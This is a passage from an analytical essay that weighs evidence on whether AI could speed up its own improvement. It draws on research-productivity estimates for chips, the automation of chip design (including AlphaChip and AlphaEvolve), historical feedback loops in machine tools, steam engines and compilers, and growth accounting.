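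Felten's argument about Moore's law is in effect a claim about k. He held that huge gains in computing power had brought much smaller gains in what people value. If the same is true of research, the feedback loop could be weak even if β for components is very low. But the loop depends on gains in research, not on gains in people's health and happiness, so sharply diminishing benefits to society don't by themselves show that chips would contribute little to research.

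### Duplicated work

All of these calculations assume that twice the effort produces twice the progress, which is probably too generous. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which may arise because researchers duplicate one another's work. An earlier meta-analysis by the same economists found only weakly diminishing returns to the existing stock of ideas.

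Duplication changes the frozen-effort calculation in a perhaps surprising direction. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the historical growth rates require a β of about 0.1 instead of 0.2. Holding research at its 1971 level would then have given an improvement of

(1 + 0.1 × 0.35 × 43)^(1/0.1) = 2.505¹⁰ ≈ 10,000

This is ten times the earlier result. If additional researchers contributed less, Moore's law depended less on hiring them, which weakens the sceptics' example. It also weakens the optimists' example, because adding many machine workers would be less valuable in future. A closed loop would still accelerate, but it would take longer.

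### Selection of industries

The study also found declining research productivity in data on individual firms across the economy. This helps address the objection that the few industries it examined in depth (semiconductors, agriculture and medicine) might have been fields where researchers happened to be struggling. Böing and Hünermund later applied the same approach to firms in Germany and China and again found a decline. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, reviews the study alongside other papers and describes it as a striking fact that improvement takes increasing research effort across varied domains.

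Such evidence makes it unlikely that research productivity is falling only for chips, but it doesn't show that the β of chips is typical. The estimates in the first table differ by a factor of 36, which is a strong reason not to apply any one of them to AI research as a whole.

### Progress near physical limits

All of these estimates treat β as constant, but the study's data end in 2014, just before Intel's delays with its next manufacturing generation. Since then, progress in the industry may have begun to get harder at a much faster rate.

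A slowdown would lower the estimated return to research. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from two years to three over a decade, while research effort keeps growing by 6.7 percent a year. The growth rate then falls by about 4.1 percent a year and averages 28.5 percent. Research productivity falls by 10.8 percent a year (6.7 plus 4.1), so β is 10.8/28.5, or 0.38. The return to research is then about 2.6, half its earlier value but still well above the threshold.

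If a hard limit allowed transistors to shrink only a few more times, eventually no amount of research would produce further doublings in density, and past returns would be irrelevant. Thorstad reported in 2022 that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade and that most of the others thought it had already ended. But computing can also get cheaper without denser chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips still rose by 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, partly because designers specialised the chips. Specialisation also has limits, but progress in hardware would not end immediately when transistors stopped shrinking.

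### Adjusting the estimate for AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill applied the historical return of 5 to AI, and their adjustments reduced it to about 4 before any allowance for physical limits. Two of their inputs are especially uncertain: the starting figure, and the doubling they applied because better chips let firms train more capable models. Starting from 2.5, the return calculated from the industry's total factor productivity, the same adjustments give 2 instead of 4. Leaving out the doubling as well gives 1, exactly at the threshold. Both changes are pessimistic but not extreme. The doubling in particular has no counterpart in the history of chips, since better computers did not make Intel's engineers smarter.

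## Case histories: computers used to design chips

Better computers took over much of chip engineers' work without making the engineers smarter. The industry's history shows which tasks computers took over, which they left to people, and how faster chips helped produce the next generation. It can't show how quickly chips would have improved without computers, because every company had them. Any estimate of that rate depends on assumptions, whether it comes from the industry or from outsiders, as with Yudkowsky's guess about older computers at Intel.

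### From hand-drawn layouts to computed masks

In the early 1970s, people drew every transistor and wire on a chip by hand at several hundred times its real size, and technicians cut the shapes out of sheets of red film. A camera then shrank the result to make masks, the stencils through which light prints a pattern onto silicon. This was manageable for Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors. Engineers first used computers to store the drawings, flag wires that were too close together and simulate small circuits, but people still decided where everything went.

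In 1980 Carver Mead, who had given Moore's law its name, and the computer scientist Lynn Conway published a textbook that made chip design much simpler. It replaced manufacturers' long lists of rules about the width and spacing of every feature with a short set of rules. These were all stated as multiples of one basic length, so that a design could remain usable when features shrank. Designers no longer had to understand the factory. The chip designer Charles Seitz later compared a factory to a photographic printer, which uses the same paper whatever the picture shows. People still designed the circuits, but the new method gave programs a small set of rules to follow.

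Logic synthesis then removed most of the drawing. An engineer describes in text what a circuit should do in each clock cycle, and a program turns the text into logic gates, groups of about four transistors that each carry out one logical operation. Other programs place the gates and route the wires between them. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a plan that chip companies and their suppliers wrote together, dates this way of working to 1990 in *Design* (2011). People still had to decide what the chip should do, divide it into parts and write the text.

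Designers also had to find the mistakes in their circuits. Simulators took over tracing signals through a circuit, and designers came to depend on them. Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, give a rule Seitz liked: "Do not design what the simulator cannot simulate." But engineers still write the tests, decide what counts as correct and work out why a test failed. According to ITRS's *Design* (2001), microprocessor teams by then had two verification engineers for every designer. Ten years later, ITRS described verification as a bottleneck that had reached crisis proportions.

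Computers also help manufacture chips. For many years the light that printed the most advanced chips had a wavelength of 193 nanometres, several times the size of the smallest features, so the printed pattern was distorted. Software now simulates the distortion and alters the shapes on the mask to compensate. Nobody could do this by hand for a modern chip. Process engineers still develop the light sources and light-sensitive materials, and they have to print real wafers to check the simulation.

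Mask correction matters for the feedback loop because it helps make features smaller, whereas the earlier steps mostly helped designers use the transistors that factories could already make. It shows that extra computing can speed up manufacturing improvements, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Jed, the former Intel employee in the 2008 debate, had cautiously assumed that it would not speed them up at all.

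### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s the industry worried that designers could not keep up with the factories. Spencer and Seitz reported that chip complexity was growing by about 60 percent a year and designers' productivity by only about 20 percent. In 1997 SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, estimated a smaller gap, with annual growth of 40 percent in manufacturing and 20 percent in design. To use every transistor available, a company would need a design team 4.7 times as large after ten years by SEMATECH's figures, or 18 times as large by Spencer and Seitz's.

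However, *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) reports that the industry never felt the gap's effects. ITRS figures for 2011 suggest this was partly because designers' productivity grew faster than expected. The average designer completed 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2011, or growth of 31 percent a year. Transistor counts that double every two years grow by 41 percent a year. At these rates, chips become about 1,450 times as complex over 21 years and designers 300 times as productive, so a team would need to be only about five times as large.

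The remaining gap may still have limited how dense chips became. ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) reports that from 2007, each generation of manufacturing technology would have allowed the traditional doubling of transistor density, but the density of actual products increased by a factor of only 1.6. At that rate, products would be about four times as dense after three generations, instead of eight times. ITRS called this a "design capability gap", which suggests that factories could make more transistors than designers were managing to use.

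### Estimates of design cost without better design technology

ITRS also estimated what chips would have cost to design if methods had not improved since 1990. It calculated the hardware design cost of a typical chip for a portable device at both current and 1990 productivity.

| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates in the example chip | 3 million | 48.9 million |
| Gates per designer per year | 91,000 | 1.2 million |
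| Designer-years needed | 33 | 41 |
| Estimated design cost | $15 million | $26 million |
| Designer-years at 1990 productivity | 750 | 12,200 |
| Estimated cost at 1990 productivity | $342 million | $7.7 billion |

The ratio for 2011 is 300, which is the growth in productivity since 1990. No company would have spent $7.7 billion designing a chip for a portable device. Companies would have built simpler chips, or used the extra transistors for memory, which repeats one small cell millions of times and takes much less design work per transistor. Better methods were therefore essential for complex chips, but Moore's law would not necessarily have slowed down 300-fold without them.

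Also, computers produced only part of the gain. The ITRS listed the improvement from each new method, and multiplying together the figures for each type of method gives the following split.

| Source of the gain, 1990–2011 | Increase in gates per designer-year |
|---|---|
| Reusing circuit blocks from earlier designs | 18 times |
| Repeating identical processor cores on one chip | 2 times |
| Better software for layout, synthesis, verification and modelling | 5 times |
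| Engineers who handle a block from description to layout | 1.6 times |
| All together | 300 times |

Better software made designers five times as productive over 21 years, a gain of about 8 percent a year. Without the new software but with every other improvement, the 2011 chip would have cost about $130 million to design. This estimate is more realistic than $7.7 billion, but it is still rough, because engineers need software to connect reused blocks and check that they work together. It also leaves out all the work that computers had already taken over by 1990, including the first wave of logic synthesis.

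Design reuse is a separate feedback loop, since old chip designs become parts of new ones. But it makes gate count a misleading measure of design work. When an engineer copies a processor core 16 times, the number of gates rises 16-fold with hardly any more design work.

The data are uncertain too. The consultancy Gartner Dataquest measured productivity for the ITRS, but a Japanese working group's estimate for 1999 was 6 to 12 times higher, depending on whether the circuits were new or reused. Using the Japanese figure for current productivity would make the gain since 1990 even larger.

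One can use these figures to estimate the strength of the loop. At the rates that Nordhaus found, computing power per dollar rose about 33,000-fold between 1990 and 2006. All the software that made designers five times as productive appeared in that period. If the extra computing power caused that entire gain, the elasticity is about 0.15. If it also made possible all the other gains up to 2006, for a total rise of 50-fold, the elasticity is 0.38. Both assumptions overstate the contribution of computers, because people wrote the software and designed the blocks. Even so, both estimates are well below 1, the value for Yudkowsky's uploads. They also cover only design, and better design raises the number of components on a chip less directly than better manufacturing does.

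### Larger chips used up the extra speed

Engineers design each generation of chips on computers built from the previous one, which Seitz described as technology "feeding on itself". But he added that the tools improve on exactly the same curve as the demand placed on them. Chip designs grew as fast as the computers did, so faster computers did not keep shortening design schedules.

Suppose simulating one clock cycle takes an hour for every billion gates. If the next chip has twice as many gates and the computer running the simulation is also twice as fast, the simulation takes the same time as before. Without the faster computer it would take twice as long. Removing this loop would therefore slow the engineers down, but the loop doesn't make each generation arrive sooner than the last. In practice the work often grows faster than the number of gates, because the possible combinations of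 signals multiply. ITRS pointed out that finding the best layout is also computationally intractable, so software looks for good approximations instead.

Automation also moved the bottleneck from design to verification. In a 2001 microprocessor team with 10 designers and 20 verification engineers, a program that did all of the designers' work would have reduced the team by a third and raised output per person only 1.5 times. Further gains would have required better verification.

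### Process engineering and the cost of factories

Computers contributed less to the manufacturing advances behind Moore's law. Spencer and Seitz trace the major innovations, apart from some design and simulation software, to industrial laboratories such as Bell Labs, Texas Instruments, Fairchild and IBM. Researchers there found ways to grow purer crystals, implant atoms in silicon with ion beams and etch finer lines with reactive gases. This work required physical experiments. The 2001 and 2011 editions of the roadmap both report that the industry invested far more in process technology than in design technology.

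Factories also became more expensive with every generation. Rock's law, named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The figures in *Engines of Progress* show slightly faster growth. Intel built its first factory in 1970 for less than $5 million, and Spencer expected a new one to cost about $2 billion in 2000. That is at least a 400-fold increase in 30 years, or a doubling about every three and a half years. A single machine for printing patterns on wafers cost $10.5 million in the mid-1990s, and Spencer estimated that developing the next printing technology would cost nearly $350 million, more than any one company could afford.

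Transistors still became cheaper, because the number a factory could make rose faster than the factory's cost. But the industry could pay for the next factory only if it sold far more chips. Spencer noted that factory costs were growing faster than the industry's revenue, and predicted, not very seriously, that by 2050 one factory would supply the whole world.

A company with perfect design software would still have needed sales to pay for factories and laboratories, and it would have had to wait for process engineers to finish their experiments.

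### The roadmap as a shared target

The steady pace of Moore's law was partly the result of planning. A chip company can't start a new generation until its suppliers have the right printing machines, chemicals and test equipment, but suppliers don't want to develop a machine years before anyone will buy it. A shared roadmap solved this by setting out what every part of the industry would need, and when, for the next 15 years. According to Kahng (2002), a chip-design researcher who worked on it, more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition through associations in Japan, Taiwan, Korea, Europe and the United States. He wrote that the industry could not progress without such coordination.

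Kahng also listed a tension between "requirement" and "prediction", since the roadmap's figures served as both. The 2001 edition, for example, lists as a requirement that the number of transistors each designer completes per year rise about 100-fold by 2016. Its tables marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet. If suppliers direct their research towards such a target, they are more likely to meet it, which makes Moore's law partly self-fulfilling.

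Planning of this kind can also hide the effect of the feedback loop. Suppose that better design software reduces the work needed for a new generation by 10 percent. A company in a race would finish early, but a company whose suppliers all plan for a two-year schedule gains little by doing so, and may instead employ fewer engineers or give the spare ones other work. The software then lowers research spending while the doubling time stays at two years. The roughly 18-fold rise in research effort might have been even larger without the tools, but no company's records show how much larger.

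The roadmap probably made progress steadier, and perhaps faster, but physics and cost still limited which targets chipmakers could meet. Clock speeds stalled around 2005 despite the industry's plans, and product density fell short of its traditional doubling soon afterwards.

### AlphaChip

AI systems have recently taken on parts of chip design that conventional software did less well. The best-known example is AlphaChip, which Google researchers introduced in 2020 and described in *Nature* in 2021. It decides where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory, a task called macro placement. It places the components one at a time on a grid and learns from a score based on wire length, wire crowding and component density.

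AlphaChip is part of an unusually direct feedback loop. It trains on blocks from earlier generations of TPUs, Google's AI chips, before placing the blocks of a new one, and Google trains and runs its AI models on these chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that the system has produced "superhuman" layouts for every TPU generation since 2020. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, and the system outperformed human experts by a wider margin each time. All of these claims come from AlphaChip's developers.

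Outside researchers disputed the performance claims. Cheng and colleagues ran the main independent test, which first appeared as an invited conference paper and was later revised as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). In November 2024 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov used that test and a study by a second team at Google to argue that AlphaChip did worse than commercial software and an older search method.

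Goldie and her co-authors replied that Cheng and colleagues had not tested the published method. Their main objections to the 2023 version were these:

| | *Nature* paper | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on other chip blocks | 48 hours | none |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 |
| Size of manufacturing technology | below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm |

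Goldie and colleagues also objected that the outside team had stopped training too early. *Nature* reviewed the paper and published an addendum in September 2024, which they see as upholding their work. They point out that Markov held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software. But the three of them developed AlphaChip, so they have an interest in its reputation too.

For anyone interested in feedback loops, the most serious objection is the missing practice. AlphaChip benefits from earlier chips through practice, so a test without it measures the placement method but not what the method gains from experience. In Google's experiment on a public processor design, a system without practice needed 48 hours to approach the quality that a practised one reached in 6.

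Comparisons with the best alternatives are harder to check, because software licences prohibit Google from publishing a detailed comparison. In a blind internal study in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program in 13 of 20 cases, with 3 ties, and another in 15 of 20, with 4 ties. Google has used many AlphaChip layouts in its products. Since a poor layout would harm a very expensive project, this is fairly good evidence that its engineers find the system useful, but weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best current software. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many training examples and proposes learning from human experts' layouts instead.

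Neither Google nor AlphaChip's critics have measured how much sooner Google finished a TPU because of AlphaChip. Macro placement is one step in a process that takes months or years, so even a program that placed macros perfectly within hours might shorten the whole project only slightly.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on Google's language model Gemini, works on a wider range of problems and comes with more useful measurements. Gemini generates changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the system combines and alters the best versions in the next round. The method works when a computer can score the results quickly and reliably, for example by measuring a program's speed or a circuit's size.

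Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign tasks to the computers in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing power. It also rewrote an arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits, subject to the usual verification. Google Cloud adds that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. One of its circuit designs is now part of the next generation of TPUs, and in two days it found better rules for managing fast memory, a task that had taken people months. No outside group has checked these figures.

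The training result shows how a bottleneck limits such gains. If speeding up one piece of code by 23 percent cut total training time by only 1 percent, that code took up about 5 percent of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that.

Together, the savings in the data centres and in training are equivalent to about 1.7 percent more computing power. If a company's computing power doubles every nine months, as total sales of AI chips do, it gains that much in about a week. If 1.7 percent more computing power let AlphaEvolve find 1.7 percent more savings, the next round would yield 1.73 percent instead of 1.70. The savings are worth a great deal of money to Google, but on these figures they would barely speed up later rounds of improvement.

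This calculation covers only the two savings that Google has put in these terms, and AlphaEvolve's other uses may matter more. Substrate, a company that works on chip manufacturing, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster, which let it simulate much larger areas. This is the same route into manufacturing as mask correction. But Google doesn't report any effect on Substrate's physical experiments or on when Substrate expects to make chips.

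### Chip-design agents in 2025 and 2026

Logic synthesis still left people to write and check the description of a circuit, and newer agents use language models to do this work. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of autonomous chip design, describes several of them. VerilogCoder plans a circuit, writes its description in the language Verilog and traces the signals in a simulation to find its mistakes. Saarthi, which its developers present as the first AI formal verification engineer, tries to prove that a design meets its specification. These agents operate the existing design software, so they are subject to its limits.

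Companies that sell design software have started to offer agents of this kind. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites two announcements from February 2026, in which Cadence introduced its ChipStack AI Super Agent and Siemens added a set of agents to its Questa One verification software. Both companies promise faster design, but their press releases can't substitute for measurements. Researchers have built benchmarks for such agents. HWE-Bench tests whether they can repair bugs from real hardware projects, and Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems covers both design and verification. A high score on either would show that an agent can do these tasks, but not how much sooner a company using it would finish a chip.

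Agents that can verify chip designs could make a much larger difference than agents that only write them, since most engineers on microprocessor teams were already doing verification in 2001. That year, ITRS put the design time for a new system on a chip at 12 months. If agents cut that to one month, a company could release specialised chips far more often, which would benefit AI developers. These chips would still use the current manufacturing process until engineers developed the next one and someone paid for the factory.

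## Case histories: machine tools, steam engines and compilers

Technologies contributed to their own improvement long before chips existed. Workshops used lathes to make better lathes, and steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. More recently, programmers have used compilers to translate the code of newer compilers. Each had a feedback loop, but none of the surviving records shows doubling times that kept getting shorter.

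### Machine tools

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. To cut a screw, it also moves the tool along the metal at a steady rate, controlled by a long threaded rod called the lead screw. Any error in the lead screw reappears in the screws the lathe cuts, so lathes would never have become more accurate if they had only copied their own parts.

Machinists got around this with methods that reveal errors or cancel them out. One such method produces the flat surfaces that guide a lathe's moving parts. If a worker rubs two metal plates together and scrapes off the high spots, they will eventually fit, but perhaps only because one bulges and the other is hollow. A third plate solves the problem. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the three plates bulge, with negative numbers for hollows. If every pair fits, then

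a + b = 0, b + c = 0, a + c = 0

The only solution is that all three are zero, so workers can make plates without bulges or hollows even if they have no flat plate to copy.

Measuring instruments are the other part of the loop. A micrometer measures small distances with a fine screw. If a full turn moves the screw 0.5 millimetres, a hundredth of a turn moves it 0.005 millimetres. A more regular screw makes a more accurate micrometer. A machinist can use that micrometer to find and correct errors in the next lathe's lead screw, so that the lathe cuts more regular screws.

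As in chip design, this loop makes further progress possible but doesn't necessarily speed it up, because a more accurate lathe helps machinists with only some of their work.

The gains in precision were large but are hard to put on one scale. In 1776 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, wrote that the ironmaster John Wilkinson had bored a 50-inch engine cylinder with errors smaller than the thickness of an old shilling (a little over a millimetre). By the 1850s the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth had an instrument that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch. That is about 50,000 times finer, but the two figures don't give a doubling time because the first is the error in a large finished part and the second is the sensitivity of a measuring device. Records of the industry's size are also poor. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, described "a data problem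 of formidable proportions" for the United States. Without a series for either precision or research effort, economists can't estimate the return to research as they did for chips.

Historians know more about where the improvements came from. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1963) studied the American industry and described what he called technological convergence. Makers of products as different as guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to cut, drill and grind metal, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the others. In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, Bresnahan (2019) applies the same idea to computing and emphasises how competing suppliers built up a pool of knowledge through collective learning.

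Toolmakers applied some of this knowledge directly to toolmaking. Joseph Brown designed his universal milling machine of 1862 to cut the spiral grooves in twist drills, which workers had been filing by hand. But the request for the machine came from a company that made muskets for the American Civil War. New industries brought toolmakers new problems and paid for the solutions. Much of the growth therefore depended on demand from outside the loop.

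### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then condensed the steam with a jet of cold water, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed a piston into the cylinder, which worked a pump. Allen (2010) explains in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that people used these engines mainly to drain mines, and that coal mines had very cheap fuel. Some engines burned waste coal the mine could not have sold. Draining the mines gave access to more coal, which could power more engines. Later engines also blew air into furnaces, which produced iron for building engines, and pulled the trains that carried coal and iron to customers.

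This loop hardly got started where coal was expensive. Cornwall's copper and tin mines got their coal by sea and then by mule, which often doubled its cost. A large engine could burn 12 tons a day, or 80 mule loads. According to Cornish Mining WHS's *Engineers and inventors*, Cornwall had only five Newcomen engines in 1727 and about 20 in 1740.

But expensive coal also gave Cornish mine owners a strong reason to want better engines, whereas owners of coal mines could afford to waste fuel. Steam engines therefore improved most under different conditions from those that helped them spread.

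Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. A horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds of work, so

coal per horsepower-hour = 84 × 1.98 million / duty

The table uses this formula to combine Allen's figures for 1727 and 1847 with duties from Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001) and William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*.

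| Engine | Duty (millions) | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen engine, 1727 | 3.8 | 44 |
| Average of 15 engines at Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | 30 |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.5 | 17.6 |
| James Watt's first pumping engines | 18 | 9.2 |
| Watt's mature design | 26 | 6.4 |
| Cornish engine, 1847 | 55 | 3 |

Steam engine efficiency rose almost 15-fold in 120 years, which is 3.9 doublings, or one every 31 years. The doubling time was about 34 years before Smeaton's engine of 1772 and 29 years after it. With so few data points, that difference is too small to count as acceleration. Chips, by comparison, went through more than 21 doublings in 43 years.

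Progress probably slowed later. The figure for 1847 is close to the Cornish average, but Pole reported in 1844 that the best engines had a duty of over 100 million, or about 1.7 pounds of coal. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, a discussion of Allen's work, says that the best engines of the late 1800s used less than one pound. If coal use fell below one pound in the 1890s, a 70 percent rise in efficiency took about half a century.

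Physics made a slowdown inevitable. A pound of good coal releases about five horsepower-hours of heat, so even an engine that turned all of it into work would burn 0.2 pounds per horsepower-hour. Efficiency could therefore double fewer than eight times from the level of the 1727 engine, and engineers had achieved half of those doublings by 1847. The number of possible doublings is actually lower still, because no heat engine can turn all of its heat into work.

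### Investment and shared results in Cornwall

Watt's main improvement was a separate chamber for condensing the steam, so the engine did not have to heat and cool the same cylinder on every stroke. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), Smeaton found that a Watt engine burned exactly half as much coal as his own best Newcomen engine. Watt patented the idea in 1769, and an Act of Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Boulton and Watt charged mine owners a third of the value of the fuel they saved. They also refused to license the patent to other engineers, which held up Jonathan Hornblower's work on an engine he had developed in 1781. Nuvolari concludes that the patent seriously harmed innovation.

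When Watt's patent expired, Cornish engines did not improve immediately. Mine owners enjoyed the savings and neglected maintenance. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and left others free to copy it. Average duty (the work an engine did per bushel of coal) rose steadily over the next few decades through many small changes that nobody could credit to one inventor. Nuvolari attributes this largely to the sharing of results. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they gained from improvements across the whole district, while engineers used the reports to advertise their skill. But Trevithick's design appeared at almost the same time as the reports, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sharing.

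Nuvolari also found that the rate of improvement depended heavily on investment in mining. Duty rose quickly while copper mining expanded, but after the 1850s the industry went into recession and average duty slowly declined, even though the monthly reports continued until 1904.

When outside investment dried up in Cornwall, the existing engines and the published knowledge about them were not enough to keep efficiency rising. The history of chips has no comparable period. The Cornish evidence is imperfect because average duty depends on the age and upkeep of engines as well as on the best available design. Cornwall also produced no coal, so its decline doesn't show how strong the loop was in the coalfields.

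### Compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. An optimizing compiler is also designed to produce instructions that do the same job faster. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile its own source code. This makes compilers the most literal example of a technology that works on itself.

Suppose that programmers have written the source code for a new compiler with better optimizations:

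1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result, which we can call A, produces faster programs, but A itself runs slowly because the old compiler chose its instructions.
2. A translates the same source code. The result, B, follows the same rules as A but runs faster.
3. B translates the source code once more. Since A and B follow the same rules, they turn the same source code into the same instructions, and the result is an exact copy of B.

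If the new optimizations make programs 1.2 times as fast, a job that takes A 60 minutes takes B and every later copy 50. B's extra speed doesn't produce new optimizations. Compiler developers use this lack of further change as a test, because a difference between the last two copies suggests a bug. Any further gain requires new source code, which has traditionally meant more work by programmers.

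New optimizations have come slowly. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed what is now known as Proebsting's law, that better compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He assumed that optimization makes a program about four times as fast, which is two doublings, and that researchers had been working on it for 36 years. Scott (2001) explains in *On Proebsting's Law* that Proebsting chose these numbers to get 18 years, to match the 18 months of Moore's law.

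Scott tested the estimate by running standard programs with optimization switched on and off, and dated the start of compiler research to 1955. Two later tests compiled the same code with older and newer versions of a compiler. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compared versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (da Silva, Leite and Pereira, 2025) compared versions 5 and 14 of the gcc compiler.

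| Test | Increase in program speed | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, ordinary programs | 3.3 times | 45 years | 26 years |
| Scott, scientific programs | 8.1 times | 45 years | 15 years |
| LLVM | about 1.1 to 1.2 times | 10 years | 40 to 75 years |
| gcc | 1.37 times | 9 years | 20 years |

None of these tests is definitive. In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, Lopes and Regehr (2018) object to comparisons like Scott's because "unoptimized" has no fixed meaning. Scott acknowledged that his compiler still improved code somewhat with optimization switched off, which would make the measured gain too small. The LLVM test used a code library that programmers had already tuned by hand, leaving less for a compiler to improve, and the blogger warned readers not to take it too seriously. The gcc test used a single artificial program. Lopes and Regehr think that 18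 years is probably too optimistic, and none of the results comes close to the pace of Moore's law.

The newer compilers also take longer to run. Compilation with full optimization took 42 percent longer with gcc 14 than with gcc 5, and about twice as long with the newer LLVM as with the older one. Programmers working on a compiler therefore wait longer for each new build on the same hardware. Although a compiler can speed itself up, the extra work it does for other programs has more than cancelled the gain.

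Lopes and Regehr propose a stronger loop, in which software would search for code that a compiler handles badly, find faster versions and prove that they do the same thing. Developers would then add these to the compiler as general rules and repeat the search. Unlike self-compilation, this process can produce something new in every round, but they expect it to continue only until the compiler performs most of the worthwhile optimizations that its rules can express.

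AI systems could resemble either process. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code for training Gemini, Google could get that gain only once, just as a compiler can get faster only once by compiling itself. But AlphaEvolve can also search for further improvements, which an ordinary compiler can't do.

### Comparing the limits

A physical ceiling limited steam engines, but nobody could have calculated it in 1727, because scientists did not work out the relationship between heat and work until the nineteenth century. Nobody could have told from the early record how many doublings were left. Compilers have a ceiling too, since a program can run only as fast as the processor allows. That ceiling is much harder to calculate, because finding the best possible instructions is often computationally intractable.

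Demand was a separate constraint. Cornish engines stopped improving on average when mining declined, although they were still far from the physical limit. Demand can also jump once a technology becomes good enough for a new use. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how ocean steamships of the 1860s typically burned five pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. On the longest routes, they would have had to fill most of their cargo space with coal or stop repeatedly for more. More efficient engines made those routes practical. Compiler developers often have to meet demands other than speed. Lopes and Regehr note that they also have to fix bugs and support new languages and processors.

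All three technologies depended on skilled people to improve them. AI could remove this limit if it took over the work of machinists, engineers or compiler developers. It would not remove other limits, such as physical ceilings and limited demand, although AI engineers might approach a physical ceiling sooner, and AI that made an economy richer might increase demand.

### The problem with choosing successful cases

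People remember machine tools and steam engines because they kept improving for generations. Tools that improved themselves a couple of times and then disappeared rarely get long histories. Rosenberg points out in a later paper, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, that innovating firms have historically failed at high rates. Engelbart's computer tools are an unusually well-known failure, partly because other people later made his inventions successful.

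If 1,000 technologies had feedback loops and each had a 50 percent chance of stalling in any decade, about 31 would still be improving after five decades. Anyone who studied only those 31 could be misled by their perfect record of growth, because about half of them would stall in the next decade.

The choice of measure can create the same bias. Coal per horsepower-hour is a natural measure of steam engines partly because Cornish engineers cared about it and improved it so much. Measuring engines by their price, weight or the labour needed to run them might give a different rate of progress. Dates matter as well, since a study of Cornish engines that stopped in 1850 would miss the decline.

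This bias makes such cases poor evidence of how often feedback loops lead to long growth. It affects the evidence about acceleration differently, because the most successful technologies presumably had stronger loops than average, yet even steam engines did not improve at an accelerating rate. Still, choosing cases for long growth could exclude a technology that accelerated sharply and reached its limit within a few years. A fairer sample would start with every technology that people used in its own production at a given date, including the failures, and follow all of them forward.

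## Growth accounting: technology and GDP

Growth figures for a whole economy largely avoid the bias of studying only successful inventions, because a country's output depends on every technology its people use, including the ones that later failed. They also cover the broader of the two loops, in which new technology makes a country richer and the country spends part of the extra income on research. Economists measure technology's share of growth with a method called growth accounting.

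### How growth accounting works

The method divides the growth of output among capital, labour and a remainder:

g_Y = s_K × g_K + s_L × g_L + g_TFP

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and hours worked, and s_K and s_L are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. The shares serve as weights because in a competitive economy the income from an input roughly equals what it adds to output.

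Suppose that output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and that capital earns a third of national income. Capital then contributes a third of 4, or 1.3 percentage points, and labour two thirds of 1, or 0.7. The remaining 1.0 point is growth in total factor productivity, which economists use as a measure of technology. Reed College's *Case of the Day* describes this as measuring technology "through the back door", since nobody can observe its effect on output directly. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the remainder "a measure of our ignorance", and it also includes better management, changes in the mix of industries and errors in the data.

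Robert Solow published the best-known early result in 1957. Output per hour in the United States had roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed one eighth of the increase to additional capital and the rest to technical change, a term he used loosely enough to include a better-educated workforce. Later economists measured education separately, which reduced the share attributed to technical change.

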